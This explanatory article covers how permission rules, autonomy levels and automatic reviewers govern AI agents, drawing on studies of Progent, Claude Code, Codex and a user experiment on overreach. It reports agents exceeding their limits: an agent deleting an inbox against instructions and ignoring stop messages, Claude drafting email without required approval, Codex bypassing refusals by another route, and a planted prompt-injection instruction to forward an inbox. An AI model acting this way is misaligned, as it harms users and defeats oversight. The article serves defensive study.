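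An influence diagram represents a decision as a graph, with nodes for the available choices, the uncertain events and the value of the outcome, and arrows showing which nodes affect which others. A program assigns probabilities to the events, calculates the expected value of each choice and picks the choice with the highest.

A simple diagram for the email assistant might have two choices: keep the rule to ask before sending outside mail, or suspend it for one reply. A client needs an answer within 20 minutes, and the owner, who is travelling, has a 10% chance of seeing the question in time. Suppose a right reply gains 1, a wrong one costs 9, and missing the deadline costs 2. If the owner always answers correctly, keeping the rule has an expected value of

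0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7

If the assistant is right 95% of the time, suspending the rule is worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5

so the program would suspend it.

The calculation weighs the mistakes that the rule prevents against the delay it causes. But if the owner wrote the rule because they want every word to a client to be their own, the diagram omits that reason, and the program would override the rule to reply on time. The owner could add that wish to the diagram as a penalty, but would have to assign it a number. It would be simpler to mark some rules as fixed and let the system adjust only the others.

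### Learning how much autonomy is suitable

Where do the numbers in these calculations come from? Electric Elves used its designers' estimates. The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues learn some of them from people's responses. The agent chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy at which to take it:

| Level | Who acts | Feedback the agent can get |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The person | None on its own performance |
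| Verified autonomy | The agent, after the person approves | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised autonomy | The agent, while the person watches | An override, or none |
| Unsupervised autonomy | The agent, alone | None |

The agent records this feedback, uses it to estimate how the person will respond to each action in each situation, and then recomputes its strategy. An "autonomy profile" restricts which levels of autonomy the agent may use in a given situation, so it can have a lot of autonomy in one situation and very little in another. The system can widen the profile as evidence accumulates.

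Suppose a delivery robot can ask for approval before opening a door. Asking counts as a loss of 1, and opening a door wrongly counts as a loss of 10. If the person has rejected two of the first ten requests, asking prevents an average loss of 2, so the robot should keep asking. If the rate later falls to one rejection in twenty, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.5, so the robot should act alone.

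The arithmetic still works if the person misses some of the robot's errors. Suppose the robot is wrong 15% of the time and the person misses 40% of its errors, so the rejection rate is 9%. Asking then prevents an average loss of 0.9, slightly less than the loss that asking causes, so the robot is right to stop asking this person. However, its record makes it look more reliable than it is. A more careful person who caught every error would prevent an average loss of 1.5, which would make asking worthwhile, but the robot couldn't learn this from the record.

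Once the robot acts unsupervised, it also stops getting feedback. If the building then gets heavier doors, the robot has no rejections or overrides to learn from. Occasionally checking with the person would solve this, but it would mean interrupting them when, by current estimates, there is no need.

The agent must also be able to detect what the person is responding to. If someone rejects requests only when there is a meeting behind the door, and the robot has no record of meetings, the rejections will look random to it. The robot will then use the same level of autonomy for every door, which is too high for some and too low for others.

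Basich and colleagues analysed the conditions under which the learning converges, and reported benefits in the delivery and driving tests, where situations recur often enough for an agent to gather feedback. But a meeting with the division director may come up only twice a year, and an agent would have to mishandle several such meetings to learn from its mistakes.

### When is the calculation worth having?

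The advantage of computed strategies is clearest when people may not answer in time. Neither Horvitz's LookOut nor TRAC includes a plan for unanswered questions. This matters little for one person at a desk, but an agent working with a team can hold up everyone else while it waits for an answer.

Some outside evidence supports this. Scerri and colleagues reanalysed experiments by Goodrich and colleagues (2001) with remotely operated robots under four control systems, from full human control to full autonomy. The more autonomous the robot was, the less its performance suffered when the operator neglected it. Scerri and colleagues had developed their strategy model for meetings, but it predicted the same general pattern.

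The calculation is only as good as its estimates, though, and overestimating the agent's ability can do much more harm than underestimating it. In the example of the two meetings, suppose Friday's guess about the director's meeting is worth −20 but Friday takes it to be worth 4. It will ask for five minutes and then act, expecting a value of 6.0, but will get −2.8 on average, when postponing would have given it 5.0. If Friday instead treats an ordinary meeting as though it were with the director, it loses only 0.6. An agent that is unsure of its own ability should therefore assume the worse figure when the stakes are high. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents built on language models tend to be overconfident, so using their confidence estimates directly in this calculation would be risky.

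The agent's mistakes about the person matter too. Friday's model covered one decision at a time, but Scerri and colleagues pointed out that handing over many decisions at once makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. Two agents could also interrupt their users about the same meeting, when one could have waited to see whether the other would postpone it.

Users would also find it hard to predict what the agent will do, because they can read three rules in a few seconds but won't read through 2,800 states. The computed behaviour can be counterintuitive too. When the researchers raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday at first consulted its user in more states and then in fewer. It could safely postpone meetings alone when the penalty was low and safely decide not to when it was very high, so it needed the user's judgement mainly at levels in between. A user who saw only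 that Friday had stopped asking about the most disruptive changes might reasonably think it was broken.

The researchers varied the settings one at a time to test how much each mattered. Small changes around the values they used made little difference to Friday's behaviour, but around other values a small change could alter it a great deal, especially in the setting for how much a meeting is worth without the user. Someone adapting the system to another office would need to repeat these tests, which is harder than editing a rule.

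Sometimes a fixed rule does almost as well. Friday originally used a full Markov decision process to decide when to close the auctions for research speakers. The model predicted that one strategy would do for all of them, because the meetings were alike and bids came in at a fairly consistent rate. Scerri and colleagues replaced the general code with three lines that gave the human team leader time to choose and then let the agent decide. They replayed three auctions from the logs:

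| Bids received | Time left when the full calculation closed the auction | Time left when the three lines closed it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 8 | 29% | 23% |

The closing times differed by at most a few hours, though the auctions could last for days. A user could give the email assistant a similar rule: "If a colleague proposes a meeting, ask me, and accept if I haven't answered by the end of the day." This works as long as the invitations are alike. If they range from coffee with a colleague to a meeting with the division director, the user needs either a separate rule for each kind or an agent that can judge how much is at stake.

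## How are the rules written and enforced for agents built on language models?

TRAC and Electric Elves could apply a rule to every decision because their programmers had listed the possible decisions in advance. A truck's agent had a handful of plans for a new task, and Friday had a few actions in each state. An agent built on a language model has no such list. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that an ordinary program runs for it, and it composes each call as it goes.

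*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop for these agents. The model reads the user's request and outputs either a tool call or a signal that it has finished. The program runs each call and adds the result to the text the model reads next, until the model finishes or reaches a limit on steps. A call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as `send_email(to="anna@client.example", subject="Thursday", body="...")`. Some tools do only one thing, like looking up a free hour in a calendar. But a shell tool accepts any command the computer can run, so it can delete a message, install a program or start another agent. Nobody can label every possible command the way TIGER's programmers could label every plan with features such as Abandon.

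The easiest way to give such an agent a rule is to write it in the conversation. The email assistant's owner types "never delete anything permanently", and the model reads this along with the request, the emails and the results of earlier tool calls. The model will usually comply, but nothing outside it checks its next call against the rule. Michael and Roesner note that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data", so the rule has no special status among the thousands of pieces of text the model reads.

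### The agent that deleted an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost much of an inbox this way while using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog. Yue had told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

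The same arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was far larger and filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenClaw then compacted the session, replacing the older part with a shorter version. Yue says the instruction disappeared in the process, leaving the agent with its task but without the condition attached to it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

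Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were too recent to have been lost in a summary. Within about three minutes, Yue asked the agent what it was doing and sent three messages telling it to stop. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that, according to readers, OpenClaw's program recognises a plain "stop" as a command. Yue's longer messages presumably went to the model as ordinary text, which it might or might not follow.

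Yue called it a rookie mistake, but if someone who works on AI safety expected the agent to keep following the instruction, many other users probably would too.

The agent afterwards wrote that it would save the instruction as a permanent rule in a memory file that survives compaction. This would keep the instruction from being lost, but the model might still fail to follow it. Anthropic likewise explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions in a prompt, or in the file where users keep standing instructions, influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

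A rule in the program would have blocked the deletions even if the model had lost all its instructions, but the rule would have had to cover the right tool. Yue's screenshots show the agent deleting mail through shell commands, so a rule about a mail tool would not have applied.

### One tool call, checked against the rules

Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. Each of its rules has the form

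*effect* tool **when** { conditions on the arguments }, **fallback** *what to do instead*

The effect is "allow" or "forbid". The conditions can compare numbers, look for an item in a list, or match text against a pattern. The fallback can end the run, hand the decision to the user, or send a message back to the agent. The real files use a standard data format called JSON, but in the paper's shorter notation, the email assistant's three rules might look like this:

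```
allow  move_email    when { folder == "Newsletters" }

forbid send_email    when { not (to match "@ourcompany\.com$") },
                     fallback request user inspection
allow  send_email    when { to match "@ourcompany\.com$" }

forbid delete_email  when { permanent == true },
                     fallback return "Permanent deletion is not allowed."
```

The tool names are made up, and `to` is assumed to hold a single address. Progent has no separate effect for asking, so the owner writes an ask rule as a forbid rule whose fallback is to ask the user.

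Suppose the client has asked to move Thursday's meeting and the assistant wants to reply. Progent does the following:

1. It intercepts the call `send_email(to="anna@client.example", ...)` before anything leaves the computer.
2. It collects the rules for `send_email`, of which there are two, and puts the forbid rule first.
3. It substitutes the client's address for `to` in the rule's condition.
4. The address doesn't end in the company's domain, so the condition is true and the rule applies.
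5. It runs the fallback, which shows the call to the owner for a decision.

A message to a colleague doesn't meet the forbid rule's condition but does meet the allow rule's, so Progent passes the call on unchanged. If the assistant tries to permanently delete an email, it gets the error message instead of a result, and the email stays where it is. The check doesn't use a language model, so enforcement is deterministic, meaning that the same call under the same rules always has the same outcome.

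Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, the reverse of TRAC's permissive default. With only the rules above, the assistant couldn't read a message or open the calendar until its owner allowed each of those tools. If the owner forgets one, the failure is at least immediate and obvious.

Conditions on arguments leave much to the model. Under the newsletter rule, Progent checks that the destination is the Newsletters folder but not that the message is a newsletter, so the assistant could file a contract there without breaking the rule. The mail rule covers only the `to` field, so if the tool also accepts copied recipients, the owner needs a condition for those too. The owner can use a pattern to check addresses, but not to detect a promise that the team will be unable to keep.

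When Progent blocks a call, by default it returns the reason to the agent with a suggestion to "try other tools or arguments". This can lead the agent to a permitted way of finishing the job or to a gap in the rules.

### Temporary rules for a single task

Standing rules have to allow for every task the agent might do, so they are loose. An owner who sometimes wants the assistant to email clients can't forbid it from sending email, even though summarising unread mail doesn't require sending any. Shi and colleagues wanted tighter limits because of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as though they came from the user.

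Progent therefore has a language model write a temporary policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes allowing it to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy allows Slack messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the call to `send_email` because no rule allows it.

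The model that revises the policy reads the same untrusted emails, so an attacker might fool it too. Progent deals with this by comparing each new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, if it allows nothing that P didn't. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Between approvals, the agent's freedom can only stay the same or shrink.

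The user's standing rules take precedence over the temporary policy, which decides only the calls those rules don't cover. The temporary policy therefore can't override a standing rule, whether the rule forbids a call or allows it. If the user always allows mail to colleagues, for example, the temporary policy can't block that mail even during a task that involves no mail, which is a reason to keep standing allow rules few and narrow. An organisation and a developer can also add standing rules, in an agreed order of priority.

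Shi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of tasks with planted instructions, using GPT-4o for both the agent and the policies:

| | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and office tasks) | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB (ten kinds of agent) | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents did about as well at their ordinary tasks as before. These results come from the least strict configuration, which approved every expansion of the policy automatically. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

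This is strong evidence that checking tool calls works against planted instructions, but it is little evidence about the rules that users write. On AgentDojo, the only standing rules permitted harmless tools for reading information, and on ASB there were none. The researchers did write some rules for ASB by hand that stopped every attack, but they already knew which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written rules being correct and complete, and calls writing them error-prone.

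Progent also can't prevent harm that an agent does with tool calls its task requires. Yue had asked for suggestions, so a sensible temporary policy would have allowed the agent only to read mail, preventing the deletions. But if Yue had then told the agent to clean up the inbox, the policy would have had to allow deletion, and the model would again have chosen which emails to delete.

### Specifying, deriving and enforcing

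Progent is one of 21 systems proposed between 2024 and 2026 that Michael and Roesner cover in their survey of user-level permissions. The survey divides the work of such a system into three stages: the user specifies a policy, the system derives an internal version of it, and the system enforces that version while the agent runs.

| Stage | Options in the survey, from least user control to most |
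|---|---|
| Specifying | Nothing; plain language; labels for private and public data; a fixed set of choices; structured rules; any program the user likes |
| Deriving | The system ignores the user; a model predicts the policy; a model translates the user's words; an ordinary program translates them; the system uses the user's policy as it stands |
| Enforcing | The agent's own compliance; checks by outside tools; a second model's judgement; checking code that a model writes for each request; checking code that a model writes once from the policy; an ordinary program; the person, call by call |

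A rule can fail at any stage. The owner of the email assistant might write "ask before sending anything to anyone outside the company." A model could turn this into a test of whether an address ends in the company's domain. The test would treat a contractor with a company address as an insider and a colleague using a private account as an outsider. A program could enforce this test perfectly, and the owner would still get the wrong result.

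Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 systems. Twelve systems reduce the user's effort, mostly by accepting plain language or by predicting the policy. Eleven express policies in a formal system, such as a strictly typed language that lets a program detect malformed rules. Twelve enforce policies deterministically. Of the twelve that reduce effort, five also emphasise deterministic enforcement and two others have formal policies, so none of the 21 fully achieves all three. Progent's user-written rules are formal and enforced deterministically, but they have to be written in JSON.

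Michael and Roesner think the gap can be closed, since systems with two of the qualities already exist. The hardest part is probably deriving a formal rule from one easy sentence, because the sentence leaves many details open that must be filled in first. If a language model fills them in, the user needs a way to notice wrong guesses. Progent's solver can detect that a new policy is broader than the last one, but it can't check whether either matches what the user meant.

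Changing a rule later is also harder than it should be. Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two others learn from each decision to allow or refuse an action but give users no way to undo what was learned. A user who approved one email to a client in a hurry might not want that approval to be permanent.

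### Frequent prompts or automatic review

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents between late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, its browser-controlling agent mode, and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. For each, they set up a clean account, granted a few permissions such as access to Gmail, tried tasks under every setting, and withdrew the permissions. These products gave users either repeated approval prompts or an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

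ChatGPT's chat and agent modes were at opposite extremes. The chat mode asked about every action that had a permission attached, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. The agent mode had no permissions to set, and it opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking, though the chat mode needed permission to do the same.

The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Needs approval", but it didn't always ask before using a tool with that setting. In one case, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the call needed no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft is harmless enough, but a user who requires approval has presumably decided not to rely on the model's inferences.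 The only stricter setting was to block the tool.

Products have since moved further toward automatic review. By late 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started by default in auto mode, Anthropic's classifier-based review, in both the terminal and VS Code. The two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, have the most detailed published settings.

### What can users set in Claude Code?

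Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Each rule names a tool and sometimes a pattern for its use. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` in the allow list lets the agent run a project's tests in the shell without asking. A deny rule for a whole tool hides the tool from the model, while a deny rule with a pattern blocks only the matching calls.

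These rules suit programming better than email. An email assistant built on Claude Code would reach the mailbox through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In a settings file, a rule for an MCP tool can name the tool but not its arguments, so the owner's three rules would change:

| Owner's rule | Closest rule in the settings file | What changes |
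|---|---|---|
| File newsletters without asking | Allow the "move message" tool | The assistant may move any message to any folder, perhaps including the trash |
| Ask before sending mail outside the company | Ask before every use of the "send" tool | The owner also has to approve mail to colleagues |
| Never delete anything permanently | Deny the "delete permanently" tool | Nothing, if the mail service has a separate tool for this |

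To treat colleagues and outsiders differently, the owner can write a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. The hook could read the recipient's address, let company mail through and require a prompt for the rest. Hooks can tighten the rules but can't loosen them, so if an ask rule covers the call, Claude Code still prompts even when the hook approves. The owner would therefore first have to remove the general ask rule for sending email. A programmer could do this in a few minutes, but most people with an email assistant couldn't write a hook.

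Deny rules apply in every permission mode, including the one that skips almost all other checks. But a deny rule can't block the EndConversation tool while the agent has any other tool to call. On some personal set-ups, user-installed extensions called mods can also approve calls that a deny rule refuses.

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed sequence:

1. If one of the user's rules matches, it normally settles the matter.
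2. If the action only reads information or edits files in the working folder, it usually goes ahead.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and can try another way.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes the results of those calls. Text planted in a web page therefore doesn't reach the classifier directly.

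Users can influence the classifier in ordinary language. If someone writes "don't push", meaning don't upload changes, the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the restriction. Permission has to be more exact. To let the agent overwrite a shared history, the user has to name the branch as well as write "you can force-push", and the approval normally covers one action. Restrictions like "don't push" have the same weakness as Yue's instruction, because the classifier rereads them from the conversation each time and compaction can remove them. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

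Michael and Roesner's complaint about opaque review applies less to Claude Code than to the chatbot. Users can print the classifier's full rule list, see which actions it recently blocked, and approve one of them for a retry. They can also list the repositories and domains that the classifier should trust. But it blocks dozens of things by default, from mass deletion in cloud storage to switching off security tests. Few users will read the whole list, and those who do still have to guess how the classifier will apply it to their case.

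### Codex and the sandbox

Codex starts from a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the limits, which typically confine the agent to the current project's folder, and network access is off by default. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under "on-request", the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside. Under "never", it doesn't stop for approval prompts, which is almost the opposite of a never rule. That setting is fairly safe inside a sandbox but removes the last check if the user has also given the agent full access.

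Users can make exceptions with rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands that start with a given prefix. By default, the user answers the remaining requests, but a setting called Auto-review passes eligible ones to a second Codex agent. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI separated the two roles because training pushes the main agent to complete its task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the action's likely effect. Users can replace the policy with their own, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes, which gives them more control than switching the reviewer on or off.

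Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, the user would have been asked about all 720. Most of the saving in attention comes from the sandbox, which makes it unnecessary to ask about 93% of the actions.

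Automatic review misses some dangerous actions, and both companies warn users not to treat it as a guarantee.

A sandbox is more dependable for what it covers, because it restricts what an action can reach, however the agent words the command. Claude Code's documentation recommends one because its shell rules match only the text of a command and don't cover every way of running the same program. A sandbox that blocked Yue's agent from connecting to the mail service would have stopped the deletions, but it would also have kept the agent from reading the mail. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, so it doesn't restrict a mail tool connected through MCP.

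For personal agents, the danger often lies in the content of an ordinary message. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 report in the *Guardian* that Meta's personal agent, Muse, gave out a user's home address without permission, and that a buyer then turned up at the house. An agent that arranges a sale has to write to the buyer, so a rule against sending messages would prevent it from doing its job. A Progent-style rule could hold any message that contains the street and house number, if the owner thought of it beforehand, but it would miss directions to the house in other words. An ask rule for every message to a stranger would give the owner a chance to spot either the address or the directions, but the owner would have to read the whole negotiation.

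## Do the rules people write protect them?

An ask rule protects the person who wrote it only if that person reads each request and refuses the bad ones. In August 2026 Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant that did what they had asked for but also attempted actions beyond the task, which Yan calls overreach. People who wrote their own rules stopped less overreach than people who had no rules and had to approve or refuse every action.

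### A day with 18 actions

Yan recruited adults in the United States through a testing service and paid them $10 for about eleven minutes. They all followed the same scripted day, in which the assistant organized an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished some trip plans. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and replying to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach, with no attacker involved. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet and read the user's private messages.

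The participants worked under one of three designs:

- Approve every action: the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- Automatic review: a language model had judged each action before the study. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant.
- Self-set rules: the participant first chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

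Whenever the assistant asked, it described the action in the same plain words, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Self-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, self-set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It means that about 1.4 more of the seven overreach actions per person went unblocked. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups, so the groups that blocked more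 overreach weren't simply refusing everything.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but automatic review reduced it slightly more without requiring the user to write anything. The rules saved an estimated 13 seconds in total compared with approving every action, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Writing the rules took about half a minute, but a user does this only once, so the saving would probably grow over more days.

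### "Ask" postpones the decision

The 35 participants with rules wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were ask rules, 16 were never rules and 10 were allow rules. Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories. An ask rule decides nothing in advance, though it looks like the cautious middle option. The user still has to decide, in the middle of the day's work, each time the assistant proposes something in that category.

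The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them, and the rules handled these as follows:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 ran because a person approved them at a prompt. Of the 35 participants, 33 approved at least one.

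People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. At the 40% rate, they would have approved about 80 of the 199 overreaching actions in their prompts. Including the 15 that ran under allow rules, 39% of all overreach would then have run, almost the same as in the group without rules. The rules that allowed or blocked actions without asking therefore made little difference overall, and the gap between the groups came from how people answered the prompts.

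The higher approval rate held for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Automatic review | Self-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
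| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These percentages compare different sets of prompts. Someone who wrote a never rule for private information didn't get the prompt about private messages and would presumably have refused it, which pushes up the approval rate among those who did get it. This can't explain the whole gap, because counting every never rule as a refusal and every allow rule as an approval still gives 148 approvals out of 245, or 60%.

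It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Tiredness is an unlikely reason, because the group that answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons. Their ratings gave no sign of a problem, since people reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them.

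Participants had also answered two example questions in each category before the day began. In 66 cases a person's two answers differed, and 53 of those cases led to an ask rule, which is reasonable because the person wanted different things in different situations. But in 22 cases someone had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, and only 11 of these led to the matching rule, while 10 led to an ask rule. People later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions that matched their earlier "never" answers, and they approved 24.

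Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because overreach in the experiment means an action outside the assigned task, whether or not it is harmful. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and a traveller offered $12 insurance may well want it. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 people let the assistant read their private messages when nothing in the day's tasks required it.

### Would firmer rules have worked better?

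For private information, "never" would have been a better rule in hindsight. Both actions in that category were overreach, so the rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Ten people chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". But they couldn't know what would happen that day, and an assistant may have a good reason to read a bank statement on another day.

The other three categories each contained both required actions and overreach. A never rule on sending would have stopped the public post and the call to the airport, but also the reply to the dinner host, a message to a roommate and an invitation to a colleague. Four never rules would have blocked all seven overreach actions and six of the 11 required ones. With these categories, never rules could block at most two of the seven overreach actions without also blocking something the person had asked for.

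Users therefore chose "ask" so often partly because of the options they were given. "Never post publicly" would have been an easy rule to commit to, but the interface had only one setting for everything the assistant might send. A limit on the recipient or the amount would have helped with some actions, but not with the lounge pass, which cost less than the ride the user did want. The user had asked for the ride and not the pass, and a rule based on that difference needs someone or something to interpret the request.

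### Can a program tell which rule applies?

Even a "never" rule works only if the program recognises the action it covers. In the experiment, Yan had assigned every action to its category in advance, so the 31 "never" decisions couldn't fail. For real tools, Yan's permission system relies on a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to label each tool from its name, description and accepted inputs.

Yan collected 538 tools and had three people label 120 of them by action, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model's labels matched the people's on a tool's main action 90% of the time and on its complete set of actions 69% of the time. Across all 120 tools, the model matched the complete set for 72.5%, and keyword matching did so for 43%.

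Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interventions to 7%. This fallback helped so little because the model's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.6 for only three of the 120 tools. Yet when the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

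An ordinary collection of tools would probably produce fewer errors than this one. But Yan didn't test tools with misleading descriptions, which a malicious developer could write. If an email assistant's owner has banned permanent deletion, blocking the deletion tool by name is safer than relying on a model to recognise it.

### What the experiment leaves open

Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random but later recruited more people for the self-set rules alone, so the groups weren't entirely random. Of the 35 people in the self-set group, 16 came from the original sample. With those 16 alone, the rules did slightly worse than in the full group, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action and 19.0 points less than automatic review. The late recruits therefore don't explain the result, though an estimate from 16 people is rough.

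Participants couldn't lose money or files, either. People may approve a $25 lounge pass more readily when the money isn't theirs. That would affect all three groups, so it casts more doubt on the approval rates than on the differences between the designs. The day was also short. Over several weeks, a user who regretted an approval might replace an ask rule with a never rule, or get tired of the prompts and allow everything.

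The designs differed in who wrote the rules, how many prompts people received, and which actions led to a prompt, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing a rule. It also doesn't test narrow rules, rules written by experienced users, or policies made up mostly of firm decisions rather than "ask". The results give good reason not to expect rules for four broad categories to protect people who mostly choose "ask", but they don't show that user-set rules fail in general.

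### How software practitioners answer prompts

Some people who use agents at work describe a similar reluctance to commit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 22% said they refuse blanket permissions and prefer the agent to ask each time. But only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

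The practitioners' stated limits were much firmer than the rules in Yan's experiment. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% ruled out access to email and other personal information, and 56% ruled out administrator rights on their computer. In Yan's experiment, only 10 of 35 people wrote a never rule for private information. Programmers may know the risks better, but they were also asked only what they would do. Yan's participants gave firm answers in advance too, then approved 24 of the 56 actions they had ruled out. Putting a limit into the program as a never rule, rather than just keeping it in mind, means it doesn't depend on the person's attention at every prompt.

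Some interviewees also described agents overreaching in ways that no permission rule prevented. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests from Codex, which stopped asking and continued by a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The interviewees' accounts are self-reports from volunteers, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

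### How much of this is approval fatigue?

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the programming agent's permission prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. High approval rates don't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. By comparison, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do push back on some of what the agent shows them, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

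Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replacing the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates compare different people, and those who click through quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. Fatigue seems to make refusals less likely, but about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect.

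Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default. The paid testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Willison, who has no stake in the product, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11%. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

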